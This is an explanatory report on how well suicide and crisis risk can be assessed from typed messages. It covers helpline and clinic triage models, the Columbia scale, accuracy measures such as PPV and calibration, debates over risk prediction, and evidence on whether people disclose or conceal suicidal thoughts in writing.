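# How reliably suicide and crisis risk can be assessed from text alone

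## What is being judged, and how accuracy is measured

Suicide risk assessment means judging whether a person is in danger of ending their life, how serious the danger is and how soon it might come. Clinicians have long done this face to face, and crisis lines have done it by telephone, but many of these judgements are now based on text alone. In the United States, people in suicidal or other mental distress can reach the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline by call, text or online chat. Since its launch in July 2022, it has received more than 4 million texts, 3 million chats and 15 million calls, according to Pew's *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026). Contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Patients of online clinics also write to their care teams between appointments, and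 people tell AI chatbots about their distress. Some of these services also use software to flag messages that a person should read.

### Three meanings of "risk"

The phrase "suicide risk" covers three different targets, and a reader, human or machine, can be right about one and wrong about another.

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. A reader can judge whether a text shows it mostly from the words, and a second careful reader can check that judgment against the same text.

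Imminent risk is a judgement that a suicide attempt is likely within hours or days. Under the supplemental guide to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), risk is imminent when the counsellor believes there is a "close temporal connection" between the person's present state and actions that could lead to their suicide. A counsellor may conclude this when someone states both a desire and an intent to die and has the capability to act. Vibrant Emotional Health, which operates the line, wrote in its *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) that the concept still needs clear definition and ongoing refinement. Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025) studied the Israeli chat helpline Sahar in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*. On Sahar, a chat counts as imminent risk when the volunteer and an on-call supervisor decide together to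 bring in the police or the online child protection bureau. Nobody can observe imminent risk directly. If help arrives and no attempt follows, the help may have prevented one, or the person may never have been in imminent danger.

Hospital records or death registers can in principle confirm whether a person later attempted suicide or died by it. Attempts are far more common than deaths. In 2022, 1.7 million people in the United States attempted suicide and 49,000 died by it, according to figures in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, or about 35 people who attempted for each one who died. Suicidal ideation is more common still.

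In an invented example, a woman writes to a helpline late at night that she is exhausted, that most evenings she thinks about killing herself, and that she will hold on until her sister's wedding next month. The message clearly shows suicidal ideation. Most readers would lean towards judging that she is not at imminent risk, because she has named a reason to stay alive for some weeks, though a careful reader would want to ask what she expects to happen after the wedding. The message gives very little indication of whether she will attempt suicide within the year. She may find help and never come close, or she may be in danger within a single evening, because ideation rises and falls within a day and can turn into an attempt within minutes, as *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* also notes.

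### Who reads, who can ask, and what a flag sets off

On text and chat helplines, a trained person, paid or volunteer, reads each message and can ask whatever they need to. Texters to 988 first fill in a 988 Lifeline survey. The counsellor must then ask everyone two questions, ideally within roughly the first five to seven messages: whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Under the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), if the texter reports suicidal thoughts, the counsellor does a fuller assessment of desire, intent, capability and "buffers", the things that hold a person back. If the counsellor then finds imminent risk, they try to agree on a way to stay safe, and they send emergency services without consent only as a last resort. A supervisor reviews every dispatch afterwards. A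 model's flag usually comes earlier, at triage, when the service decides who gets attention first. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) report in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* that Crisis Text Line, an American texting service, used a model to move high-risk texters up the queue and cut their median wait from 8 minutes to 3. Research on text and chat helplines is still new. When Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) reviewed crisis line studies published up to May 2018 in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, they found three with outcomes for chat and none for text.

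Remote clinics work differently because a patient's message may arrive when nobody is there to answer. Swaminathan and colleagues built their system for Cerebral, an American online mental health provider whose patients use one chat channel for rescheduling, medication questions and emergencies. Before the system went live, a response took more than nine hours on average. Every ten minutes, the software collects new messages, scores them and posts the worrying ones, with a link to the patient's chart, to a channel that crisis specialists read. The specialists decide what to do, and the software does not contact anyone itself. Cerebral's definition of a crisis includes not only suicide but also thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence, self-injury without intent to die and ambiguous pleas for help. Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues (2021), in *Just in time crisis response*, focused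 more narrowly on suicide in their model of patients' messages to online therapists. Human raters graded each patient as showing no risk, risk factors, ideation, a method or a plan.

An AI chatbot both reads the text and takes part in the conversation. It can ask a follow-up question at any hour, but usually no human is reading. What happens after a conversation is flagged depends on the company. In May 2026 OpenAI began offering an opt-in feature that lets adult ChatGPT users name a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may alert, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Automated systems flag the conversation, and a small trained team reviews it before any alert is sent. The contact learns that the user has discussed suicide but gets no transcript, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* (2026). IT Brief UK adds that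 the user is told beforehand that the contact may be alerted.

### The Columbia scale

Much of this field borrows its levels from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured set of questions on ideation, plan, intent and behaviour. The short screening version, as in the University of Utah's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* form for primary care, has six questions. Five concern the past month and rise in severity:

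1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. actual thoughts of killing oneself;
3. thoughts about how one might do it;
4. some intention of acting on the thoughts;
5. a plan, wholly or partly worked out, with the intention of carrying it out.

A person who answers no to the second question skips to the sixth, on whether they have ever done, started or prepared to do anything to end their life, and whether that was in the past three months. Under the scale's general guidelines, risk is low if the highest-numbered question answered yes is 1 or 2, moderate if it is 3, and high if it is 4, 5 or 6. Asking the questions requires no clinical training, and services decide their own next steps.

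The definition of a positive C-SSRS screen varies. The Columbia Lighthouse Project's *FAQ* defines it as any high-risk answer. The review *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* found that studies usually count a yes to any recent ideation or to an attempt, and that one study excluded the passive wish to be dead. Two detectors "validated against the C-SSRS" could therefore have learned quite different definitions of a positive screen.

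*Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022) showed that the link between stated suicidal thoughts and later death can be weak. The study followed 18,684 patients who came to Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department over 20 months. A score of 3 or higher on ideation was associated with about four times the odds of suicide within a week. But of the 3,776 patients who scored that high, seven died by suicide within a week and 37 within a year, and the cut-off identified only about 41% of the patients who died by suicide within the year. About half of the high scorers were admitted to hospital immediately, which may have saved some of them, and about a fifth of all patients had missing ratings, so these figures are not a clean test of the questions. They still show that a patient can report suicidal thoughts truthfully, and a nurse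 can record them correctly, without the score predicting a death.

The C-SSRS is scored from answers to its questions, and a typed message may answer only some of them. The woman waiting for her sister's wedding has volunteered enough to score a 2, but nobody has asked her the remaining questions, so the fact that she hasn't mentioned a plan doesn't mean she has none.

### What typing removes and what it leaves

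A counsellor on the telephone can hear a flat or shaking voice, a long pause, crying, or another person in the room. A clinician meeting someone in person can also see whether they look neglected, agitated or drunk. Typed text carries none of this unless the writer mentions it. Sarcasm is also harder to recognise in writing. *In their own words*, a 2026 study of adolescents' smartphone language before suicide-related hospital stays, used a word list that detects suicide-related language but cannot distinguish active intent from a joke or exaggeration.

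One advantage of typing is that it leaves a complete record, which a supervisor can reread and a model can search. It also gives the writer time to think and to delete. Reply delays are harder to interpret than they look, since a ten-minute silence might mean that the writer is distressed or is just on a bus. Each message also comes with metadata, such as the hour, the account and any earlier contacts. Location is a weakness, because texts and chats may be linked only to an area code, which is of little use to an ambulance crew. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2026 that 988 generally routes calls by the caller's approximate location, but texts and chats only by area code or zip code. Texts should get location routing by April 2027.

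### Accuracy in 1,000 messages

Suppose a service receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 are true crises. A model screens them all and flags some for a person to review. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | True crisis | Not a crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model screens a sample with 50 true cases and 950 non-cases. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (855 of 950, also 90%). The staff who review the flags care more about positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, which is the share of flags that are true cases. Here PPV is 45 of 140, or 32%, so about two flags in three are false despite the high sensitivity and specificity.

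The cause is prevalence, the share of all messages that are true cases, which in this example is 5%. The 950 harmless messages are so many that a 10% error rate among them outweighs nearly everything the model gets right among the 50. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 320 of the 1,000 messages were crises, the same model would produce 288 true flags and 68 false ones, a PPV of 81%. Swaminathan and colleagues' first test set had roughly this mix because they had raised the share of crises to save labelling effort. In live traffic, about one message in 180 was a crisis, which makes PPV lower, and it is lower still for rarer events.

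The 90% figures also depend on a threshold. Most models give each message a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the model flags a message. Lowering that threshold catches more crises but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. With 50 crises and 950 other messages, there are 47,500 ways to pair a crisis with another message, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the crisis has the higher score. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

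A model can have a good AUC and still miss many cases. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, tested two models on conversations from SafeUT, a texting service based in Utah. The models had similar AUCs, 0.90 for a neural network and 0.88 for a simpler word-frequency model. At the thresholds used, however, the neural network identified 62% of the higher-risk conversations and the simpler model 40%.

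Choosing the threshold requires deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Swaminathan and colleagues surveyed six clinicians, managers and data scientists at Cerebral, and the group settled on treating a missed crisis as 20 times worse than a false alarm. If a message has probability p of being a crisis, the expected harm is then 20p from ignoring it and 1 − p from flagging it, so flagging is better once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

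That reasoning works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often crises occur. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 messages a 20% chance of being a crisis, about 20 of them will be. AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it measures only how well the model ranks messages, and halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. At Cerebral, live messages that scored between 10% and 50% were crises less often than their scores implied. This was predictable because the model was trained on a sample in which a third of the messages were crises.

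Accuracy figures also depend on the denominator. The Cerebral paper reports a specificity of 97% and a PPV of 66% for its live month of 102,471 messages, but the 97% covers only the 9,795 messages that had already passed a keyword filter. Over all messages, specificity was about 99.7%, which is consistent with the reported PPV; a specificity of 97% would have given a PPV of only about 15%. It also matters whether a study counts messages, conversations or people, since one person in crisis may send thirty messages and need only one of them noticed.

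All of these measures assume that somebody knows which 50 messages are the true crises. Studies identify them with reference labels, the human judgements or recorded outcomes against which they score the model, and human judges do not always agree. At Cerebral, specialists labelled every message that the model flagged. An unflagged message counted as harmless unless staff later found and reported it, so a crisis that everyone missed counted as a correct decision, and the true sensitivity may be lower than the reported 97.5%. For SafeUT the label was the counsellor's rating of the conversation, and for Sahar's imminent cases it was the decision to call in the authorities. None of the three services checked its labels against whether the person went on to attempt suicide.

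## Three views of what text can show

How far a service can trust a typed message depends on what it wants to learn from it. People who build, study and criticise systems that assess suicide risk from text hold roughly three views. Some say text shows enough to decide whom to attend to first. Others say it leaves out the best evidence, which is in a person's voice, face and manner. A third group says nobody forecasts suicide well from any kind of evidence, so services should stop sorting people by risk and find out what each person needs.

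### Text is enough for triage

The case for triage by text is that crisis services often receive more messages than their staff can answer, so they should answer the most urgent first. Swaminathan and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2020 the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988) responded to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts. Many platforms take messages in order of arrival, so someone about to attempt suicide may be behind people who could safely wait an hour. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that texters at imminent risk arrive in the greatest numbers between midnight and 4 a.m. In Caring Magazine, the organisation compared itself to a hospital emergency room, where staff treat a life-threatening wound before a broken leg. The order matters most when volume jumps, as when traffic quadrupled for two days after one November's election.

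A model can help prioritise people in danger only if they say so early, in words it can detect. When Crisis Text Line launched in 2013, its software searched each texter's opening messages for any of 50 words, which staff chose largely by instinct, and moved anyone who used one to the top of the queue. The software flagged people who wrote that they were depressed but not suicidal, and missed people who described setting out to make an attempt without using a listed word. The organisation then trained a model on the first few messages of texters whom counsellors had rated as high-risk after the conversation ended.

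That model used a measure called pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a phrase and an outcome occur together with how often they would by chance. In an invented example, 10% of conversations are high-risk and a certain phrase appears in 1% of all conversations. If the two were unrelated, the phrase would appear in a high-risk conversation 0.1% of the time. If the actual figure is 0.5%, the two occur together five times as often as expected, and the phrase counts towards moving the texter up the queue. A model of this kind can learn that people mourning a friend who died by suicide use the word "suicide" without being in danger themselves. Crisis Text Line reported fewer false alarms and fewer misses than with the word list, and its next model, built from neural networks, found many words that signalled high risk more strongly than "suicide" does.

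Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a case that illustrates the argument. On the evening of 1 December 2017, a viral Instagram post brought the service a record number of texters. One of them wrote in their opening message that they had already begun an attempt. The software put that person first, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services reached the texter within the hour. One rescue is not evidence of accuracy, but this texter had stated plainly what was happening, so the service needed only to read the message in time.

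Builders of these systems also give the model a small role. At Cerebral, specialists decide what to do about each flag, and staff still get to the unflagged messages in the ordinary course of work. A patient whose message the model misses still gets a reply, but a slower one, and a false alarm takes a specialist only a moment to check. This is a good argument for using a model in a clinic with a shared inbox. It is a bit weaker for a busy helpline, where moving one texter up the queue moves others down, so someone in danger whom the model misses waits longer than they would have without it.

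Software may also be useful as a second reader. Broadbent and colleagues point out that counsellors are in short supply and prone to burnout. Guidelines call for at least three questions about suicide, but services differ widely in how consistently they follow this guidance. A model that rates every conversation the same way could catch signs of risk that a tired counsellor missed. Bantilan and colleagues likewise meant their alerts to support the therapist's decisions as well as speed up the response.

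Finally, some people who would not call a crisis line will write to one, and without that option they may not make contact at all. Staff of the Veterans Crisis Line, interviewed for *Expanding Suicide Crisis Services to Text and Chat*, thought veterans chose text or chat because they wanted anonymity or perhaps could not use a telephone, and said that many first contacted mental health services that way. They disagreed about whether chat users and callers differed in suicide risk, and they thought chat could supplement the telephone but not replace it.

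### Typed words leave out what matters most

Gratch, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the opposing worry in *Using Automated Coding of Nonverbal Behavior During a Suicide Assessment*. They argue that suicide assessments have "historically privileged verbal report", although many patients who die by suicide denied suicidal thoughts in their last conversation with a mental health professional. Many survivors of nearly fatal attempts who were in treatment at the time say they concealed their intent. One reason for concealment is fear of what follows disclosure, such as a hospital stay.

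Besides concealment, their case rests on how hard suicidal thoughts are to report. Some people have these thoughts as images, which they can't easily put into words. Others are ambivalent, so neither answer to a yes-or-no question is accurate. Even people with milder, passive thoughts describe them differently from one setting to the next. A better question might help someone who is ambivalent, but it will not do much for someone who has decided to lie. For that person, a signal they can't control looks attractive.

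Speech researchers think the voice can provide evidence of suicide risk that patients don't report. In *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment*, Marie, Machart and colleagues (2025) object that patients can withhold their thoughts in assessments based on self-report, and suggest that the voice might reveal them. Severe emotional disturbance changes both body and thinking, which must be finely coordinated to produce speech. Depressed people tend to speak more slowly, at a lower and flatter pitch, and with more "jitter", small irregularities in the timing of the vocal folds' vibration. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* repeats an older observation that suicidal people's speech turns hollow and toneless. According to *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans*, the usual scales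 need long visits in which a clinician first builds rapport, whereas software could in principle analyse a short recording.

Findings about depression cannot safely be applied to suicide risk. In *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Assessment using Audiovisual Cues*, Dhelim, Chen and colleagues (2022) are also hopeful about voice and video, but they complain that most of the research concerns depression, whose outward signs differ from those of suicidal behaviour. They argue that most suicidal patients deny suicidal thoughts when interviewed, so the final judgement rests on the clinician's intuition and the patient's behaviour in the room. A helpline counsellor reading a chat cannot see that behaviour.

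*Shared understanding of resilient practices in the context of inpatient suicide prevention* (Berg, Rørtveit and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 18 suicidal patients and 35 staff at a Norwegian university hospital. One patient said that she tells nobody when she is suicidal, and that she has survived because staff who know her notice her silence and her face. A nurse with 24 years' experience said she can often sense the danger before a patient can express it. She described staying with patients who told her everything was fine, and often hearing from them after a while that they had had suicidal plans when they said it. The more experienced staff found formal risk procedures unhelpful because the checklists left out such signs.

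These accounts are persuasive about what good ward staff do but less useful as evidence about helplines. People remember the times when their unease proved right, and the nurse said that staff often miss the signs. Both she and the patient were also describing people who knew each other. Staff could notice that a woman had gone quiet because they knew how she usually talked, whereas a crisis counsellor, by telephone or text, is usually dealing with a stranger.

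Gratch and colleagues extend the argument to the clinician's own face. They recorded interviewers asking young adults the C-SSRS questions over video. Among the 28 participants they followed up, interviewers' smiles were associated with later suicidal behaviour, while their explicit risk ratings were not. An earlier study of an emergency-room psychiatrist found something similar. Gratch and colleagues write that in both studies the interviewer "knew with her body what she did not know ...". If this holds up in larger samples, text-only assessment loses information that even the clinician cannot report.

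The evidence that patients hide their intent comes largely from interviews in which clinicians could already see or hear them, which complicates the case for adding voice and face. If the cues were there, ordinary attention did not reliably catch them. Speech researchers accept this and conclude that software should analyse the voice. In *Detection of Suicide Risk Using Vocal Characteristics*, Iyer and Meyer (2022) ask how services can assess rising risk "in the absence of in-person cues", and they note that 50 years of traditional assessment had done little better than chance. Franklin and colleagues had concluded in a well-known review that algorithms should combine many predictors at once. Iyer and Meyer take the poor record of prediction as a reason to look for better signals, and reply that the review left out biological markers such as the voice, which "do not rely on patient testimony".

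### The channel is not the bottleneck

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Hawton, Lascelles and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of suicide risk in mental health practice*, argue that psychiatric prevention has been dominated by trying to predict suicide in individual patients, that the usual measures have repeatedly failed, and that preoccupation with them can harm patients and clinicians. Large, Ryan and colleagues, in *Can we usefully stratify patients according to suicide risk?*, find no evidence that risk assessments usefully guide decisions. Most people in any high-risk group will not die by suicide, and about half of suicides occur among people outside that group. They recommend giving every patient a thorough and sympathetic assessment, and offering everyone with suicidal thoughts treatment for problems such as depression and substance misuse.

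This reasoning has become official advice in England. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm (NG225), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff "do not use risk assessment tools and scales to predict future suicide" or repeated self-harm. Staff should also not use these tools to decide who gets treatment or who goes home, or sort people into low, medium and high risk for any of these purposes. They should instead "focus the assessment on the person's needs" and on how to keep the person safe, now and in the longer term. Mental health professionals should also write a risk formulation, an account of how the person's difficulties, strengths and circumstances fit together, and use it to shape the care plan.

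NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) gives the committee's reasons. In members' experience, services withheld some treatments from people who had self-harmed unless a tool rated them high-risk, even though the tool might be wrong. A risk category also makes risk seem fixed, so staff may overlook a new threat to someone already classed as low-risk. The committee accepted that a tool can help guide an assessment but judged that the harms outweighed this benefit.

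The committee admitted that these recommendations had little research behind them. It had asked about the benefits and harms of risk assessment, including tools that use machine learning, and found no study that compared assessment with no assessment. It relied instead on two British studies of whether the assessor's profession made a difference, neither of which reported suicides. Most of the recommendations therefore rest on the members' knowledge and experience. The committee considered asking for research on machine learning but decided against it because new evidence "would be unlikely to affect practice". In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel object that the review included very little evidence and that the guideline draws strong conclusions from it. Their objection is reasonable for prediction, since a lack of trials does not show that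 a tool fails. The advice against rationing care is easier to defend, because a service that uses a score to turn people away should have to show that the score works.

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extends the approach to all mental health practitioners in England, including those in charities and private practice. It calls sorting people into static risk categories "unacceptable" because suicidal impulses can shift within minutes. It also notes that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact.

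The ratings could carry real information even though four in five of the patients who died had a low rating. If 95% of all patients had a low rating, for example, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths, and their death rate would be nearly five times that of the rest. But because so many of the patients who died had a low rating, such a rating should not reassure anybody.

NHS England wants practitioners to spend the time on a conversation. They should ask open questions about suicide, mention that many people have suicidal thoughts so that it is easier to say yes, and work out with the person what makes acting on those thoughts more or less likely. A service user quoted in University of Oxford's *Tackling suicide risk in people with mental disorders* thought that an empathetic assessment could be the start of "a life-saving relationship". On this view, assessment is part of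 the help, whether or not it predicts what the person will do.

The documents that take this position are not independent of one another. NHS England bases its guidance on the work of Nav Kapur and Keith Hawton. Kapur also co-wrote the paper by Large and colleagues, and both men contributed to the 2025 review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, by Spittal, Guo and colleagues. A fairly small group of researchers has made the case many times, so its strength depends on the data in the reviews rather than on the number of bodies that endorse it.

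### Where the views part

A helpline can triage by text without contradicting the NICE recommendation, because the two concern different targets. For the woman who will hold on until her sister's wedding, a triage model only has to detect that she has written about killing herself and bring a counsellor to her sooner. NICE objects to predicting whether she will later attempt suicide and to using that prediction to decide what care she gets. NHS England expects staff to act at once on urgent danger and to tell colleagues how worried they are and over what period, for instance that they are very concerned about someone's safety today.

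The two would conflict if people missed out on care because of a low score, for example if unflagged texters waited so long that they gave up. Loose wording also causes confusion. Crisis Text Line wrote that its model "learned to predict risk of suicide", but it was trained on conversations that counsellors had tagged as being about suicide. Such a model predicts what a counsellor will conclude, which is a more modest and much easier task than predicting suicide risk.

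People who favor assessing voice and facial expression disagree more deeply with both other views, though there is some common ground. NHS England tells practitioners to watch body language and not to take a denial at face value. It also warns that autistic people may show less of what they feel in their faces and movements, which is a problem for any human or machine observer.

Much of the remaining disagreement is over evidence about whether people in danger say so in writing. Triage needs a good share of them to do so, though not all. If most people who deny suicidal thoughts in an interview would also hide them in a chat, a faster queue will mainly serve those who are already candid. But the text will include some of what a listener might have heard in their voices if people find it easier to disclose by typing.

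A fair test of how much voice and face add to text would compare them with what a counsellor can learn by typing another question. It would count only information that someone who has never met the person could use.

It also matters what the models detect and what their builders score them against. To find messages for their raters to grade, Bantilan and colleagues looked for patients whose therapists had responded with suicide-prevention steps. This is an efficient way to find clear cases, but patients whose therapists noticed nothing were less likely to enter the data, and an alert would be most useful for those patients.

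How accurate a service needs to be depends on what it does when it flags someone. Moving someone up a queue by mistake makes other people wait a few minutes longer. Alerting a relative by mistake breaches the person's confidentiality, and sending the police by mistake can frighten someone out of ever asking for help again. NHS England notes that fear of hospital often stops people from disclosing suicidal feelings, so false alarms with serious consequences could reduce the disclosures that text triage depends on.

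## Whether people disclose suicidal thoughts in writing

Many people will disclose suicidal thoughts in writing when a service asks about them. In 2015, people who wanted to chat with the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988) first filled in an automated survey that asked about suicidal thoughts. Researchers later compared the survey answers with the transcripts of 1,034 chats from that year. Coders used a form developed for the study to record what each transcript showed about the person's risk and what the counsellor did.

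Of the 1,034 chatters, whose median age was 21, 869 (84%) reported current or recent suicidal thoughts in the survey. Counsellors built rapport in 93% of those 869 chats and worked on solving problems in 70%, but assessed suicide risk in only 68%. In about 280 chats, then, counsellors did not assess suicide risk even though the person had just disclosed suicidal thoughts in writing, though some people may have left before the counsellor got that far. How counsellors assessed risk, and how much the transcript showed about it, also varied with the survey answer.

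If a transcript never mentions suicide, the person may have had no suicidal thoughts, or they may have reported them in the survey and assumed that the counsellor knew. A reader or model that sees only the conversation can't distinguish these cases. The 84% measures only suicidal ideation reported in answer to a direct question, so it doesn't show how many of the 869 were at imminent risk or how many would have raised the subject unprompted.

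Services that rely on counsellors to note suicidal thoughts report much lower figures. Kohls, Guenthner and colleagues (2022), in *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*, studied krisenchat, a free German service that counsels young people over WhatsApp and SMS. Its counsellors had tagged 1,444 of 6,962 users (20.7%) for suicidality. Crisis Text Line counsellors rated 23% of about 86,000 texters over a year as having suicidal thoughts. Part of the gap arises because different people contact each service, since the Lifeline had suicide prevention in its name and the other two take any personal crisis.

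Part of the gap probably arises because every pupil in a survey is asked about suicidal thoughts, whereas a counsellor's tag depends on the subject coming up. Kohls and colleagues note that about 40% of respondents in German school surveys report suicidal ideation. It would be strange if young people who seek help in a crisis were half as likely to have such thoughts as their classmates. The surveys may also cover a longer period. The tagged users had more sessions than the others (6.0 on average, against 3.2) and sent more messages in each. People with suicidal thoughts may need more help, but a longer conversation also gives the subject more chances to come up.

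### Chat compared with the telephone

Some people who run crisis lines think that chat brings in people at higher risk than the telephone does. Heather Kam, a programme manager at Vibrant Emotional Health, says in Crisis Now that chat reaches younger people with more acute needs who might not otherwise contact a crisis service. The Veterans Crisis Line responders, who worked on both channels, disagreed with each other about whether chat users are at higher risk.

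Two Dutch papers from 2009 compared chat and telephone support at the Kindertelefoon, a children's helpline. *Children's experiences with chat support and telephone support*, which surveyed 902 children before and after they made contact, found that they felt better afterwards and saw their problems as less severe. The results slightly favoured chat. In *Counseling children at a helpline*, both adult judges and the children themselves rated the chat conversations as better than the telephone ones. These findings are encouraging for chat as a form of help, but they concern how the children felt and how good the conversations were, so they are not evidence that children disclose more suicidal thoughts when typing than when speaking.

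Even a large difference in disclosure between chat and phone would not show that typing caused it, because different people choose each channel. In a hypothetical example, 60% of people under 25 who contact a helpline have suicidal thoughts, compared with 30% of older people, and everyone who has such thoughts discloses them on either channel. If 80% of chatters and 20% of callers are under 25, 54% of chatters and 36% of callers will disclose suicidal thoughts, a gap due entirely to age. A researcher could adjust for age, but people may also choose chat because they are more ashamed, more isolated or more afraid of being overheard, and helplines rarely have good records of these things.

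A better test would ask the same people identical questions in writing and aloud, in random order, or would randomly assign each person to one format. *Pilot mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic* comes closer to this than any helpline comparison, because the same pilots answered both a written questionnaire and an interviewer. In the questionnaire, six pilots reported current or recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Two of the six also reported suicidal thoughts to the interviewer, two told the interviewer that the thoughts were in the past, and two did not report them to the interviewer. One other pilot reported suicidal thoughts only to the interviewer.

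We would expect this pattern if writing makes disclosure easier, and pilots have a reason to be careful in an interview, since they need medical clearance to fly. But the pattern is based on seven people, and the two questions were different, because the written one covered thoughts of being better off dead, which a person can have without ever thinking of killing themselves.

The wording of a question can change many people's answers. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 of 1,570 participants answered no when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. In follow-up questions, 46 of those 332 said they had thought that they should, or maybe should, kill themselves. Another 127 reported more passive thoughts, such as wishing they were dead or could disappear. They may have thought that "seriously" ruled out what they had felt, so many of them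 were probably not hiding anything. A counsellor who asks only this question, by telephone or by text, will record them as having no suicidal thoughts.

### What typing makes easier to say, and to leave out

Some people may find it easier or safer to disclose suicidal thoughts by text than by phone. For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 people in Oregon aged 18 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts, two-thirds of whom had used a crisis text service. One man who had never used a crisis line said that suicidal thoughts are hard to say out loud and much easier to type. Another disliked phone calls because he had to answer on the spot, and preferred to write something and then revise it. Several had texted as teenagers because their parents would have heard a call, and one had lived in an abusive household where talking aloud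 could have been dangerous.

Some of these people would have said nothing if they couldn't type, so a telephone line would have missed their disclosures. Texting can also lead people to disclose suicidal thoughts aloud. One participant used text lines in college to build up the confidence to tell her therapist that she was suicidal.

But people who can edit a message can also leave out their most serious thoughts. LaForge and colleagues report that silence and time to edit let some participants adjust how much they disclosed, to get the care they wanted without involving ambulance crews or police. One woman was nervous that a text line would have her sent to hospital, as she had seen happen to people online. Another participant's friends had warned him that 988 would call the police straight away. Fewer than 1% of Crisis Text Line's conversations lead to an emergency response, but what texters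 disclose depends on what they believe will happen. One participant had spoken to enough counsellors to know the general script. Someone who knows the questions may well know which answers would bring an ambulance, so a practised texter's denial may be less informative than a newcomer's.

People hold back in conventional therapy for the same reason. Among therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts, nearly three-quarters cited fear of practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation. Shame was the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. If people who text helplines are similar, a helpline's policy on calling the police may affect their honesty more than whether they type or talk does.

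The interviews don't show how large these effects are. LaForge and colleagues recruited a convenience sample, 85% of whom belonged to a sexual minority, and such people may have particular reasons to value a silent and anonymous channel. Participants chose to do the interview by text, telephone or video, and the researchers found them about equally forthright in all three, which is weak evidence against a large effect of typing. However, each participant may have picked the mode in which they could be open. Some also found a human voice more comforting than text or expected a call to help more.

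A person can discuss suicide openly in a chat and still withhold how close they are to acting. *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* used six chats to test a tool for counsellors at the Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention. In one of them, the person was in a dangerous place and had not told the counsellor. The researchers picked the chats to cover hard situations, so one in six is not an estimate of how often this happens.

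### Denial shortly before suicide

The best-known figures on concealment come from hospital records. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, collected the charts of 76 patients from across the United States who had made fatal attempts in hospital or soon after leaving it (a few survived for a time in a vegetative state). Fifty of the charts recorded what the patient had last said about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of those 50 patients had denied any thoughts or intent. Readers of the abstract could think the 78% applies to all 76.

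Berman later found a similar pattern among 157 patients who had died by suicide, reported in *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*. Two-thirds had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, and half of those who denied them died within two days. Berman questions the common practice of fully assessing a patient's risk only if they first report suicidal thoughts.

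These studies start from people who died and look back, so they can't measure the risk of suicide after a denial. Busch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group. A high rate of denial among patients who died means little without the rate among similar patients who survived, as is true of the low risk ratings in NHS England's guidance. Busch and colleagues cite an earlier study that followed 954 patients, 25 of whom died by suicide. Those 25 had reported suicidal thoughts less often than the other patients. With so few deaths, this is weak evidence that patients' answers are useless, but it suggests that a denial should not be very reassuring.

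Some of these patients may not have been lying. Busch and colleagues found that symptoms fluctuated widely over the final week, with patients seeming to improve briefly before getting worse again, so a patient who denied suicidal thoughts may have been telling the truth at the time. Others may not count what they are feeling as suicidal, like the survey participants who said no to the first question. A proposal in Psychiatric Times (2025) would create a formal category for patients who die within 24 hours of explicitly denying suicidal intent to a clinician, with subtypes based on the mechanism behind the denial. Separating the mechanisms is sensible, but clinicians can assign the category only after a patient has died, so it is useful for research but not for clinical care.

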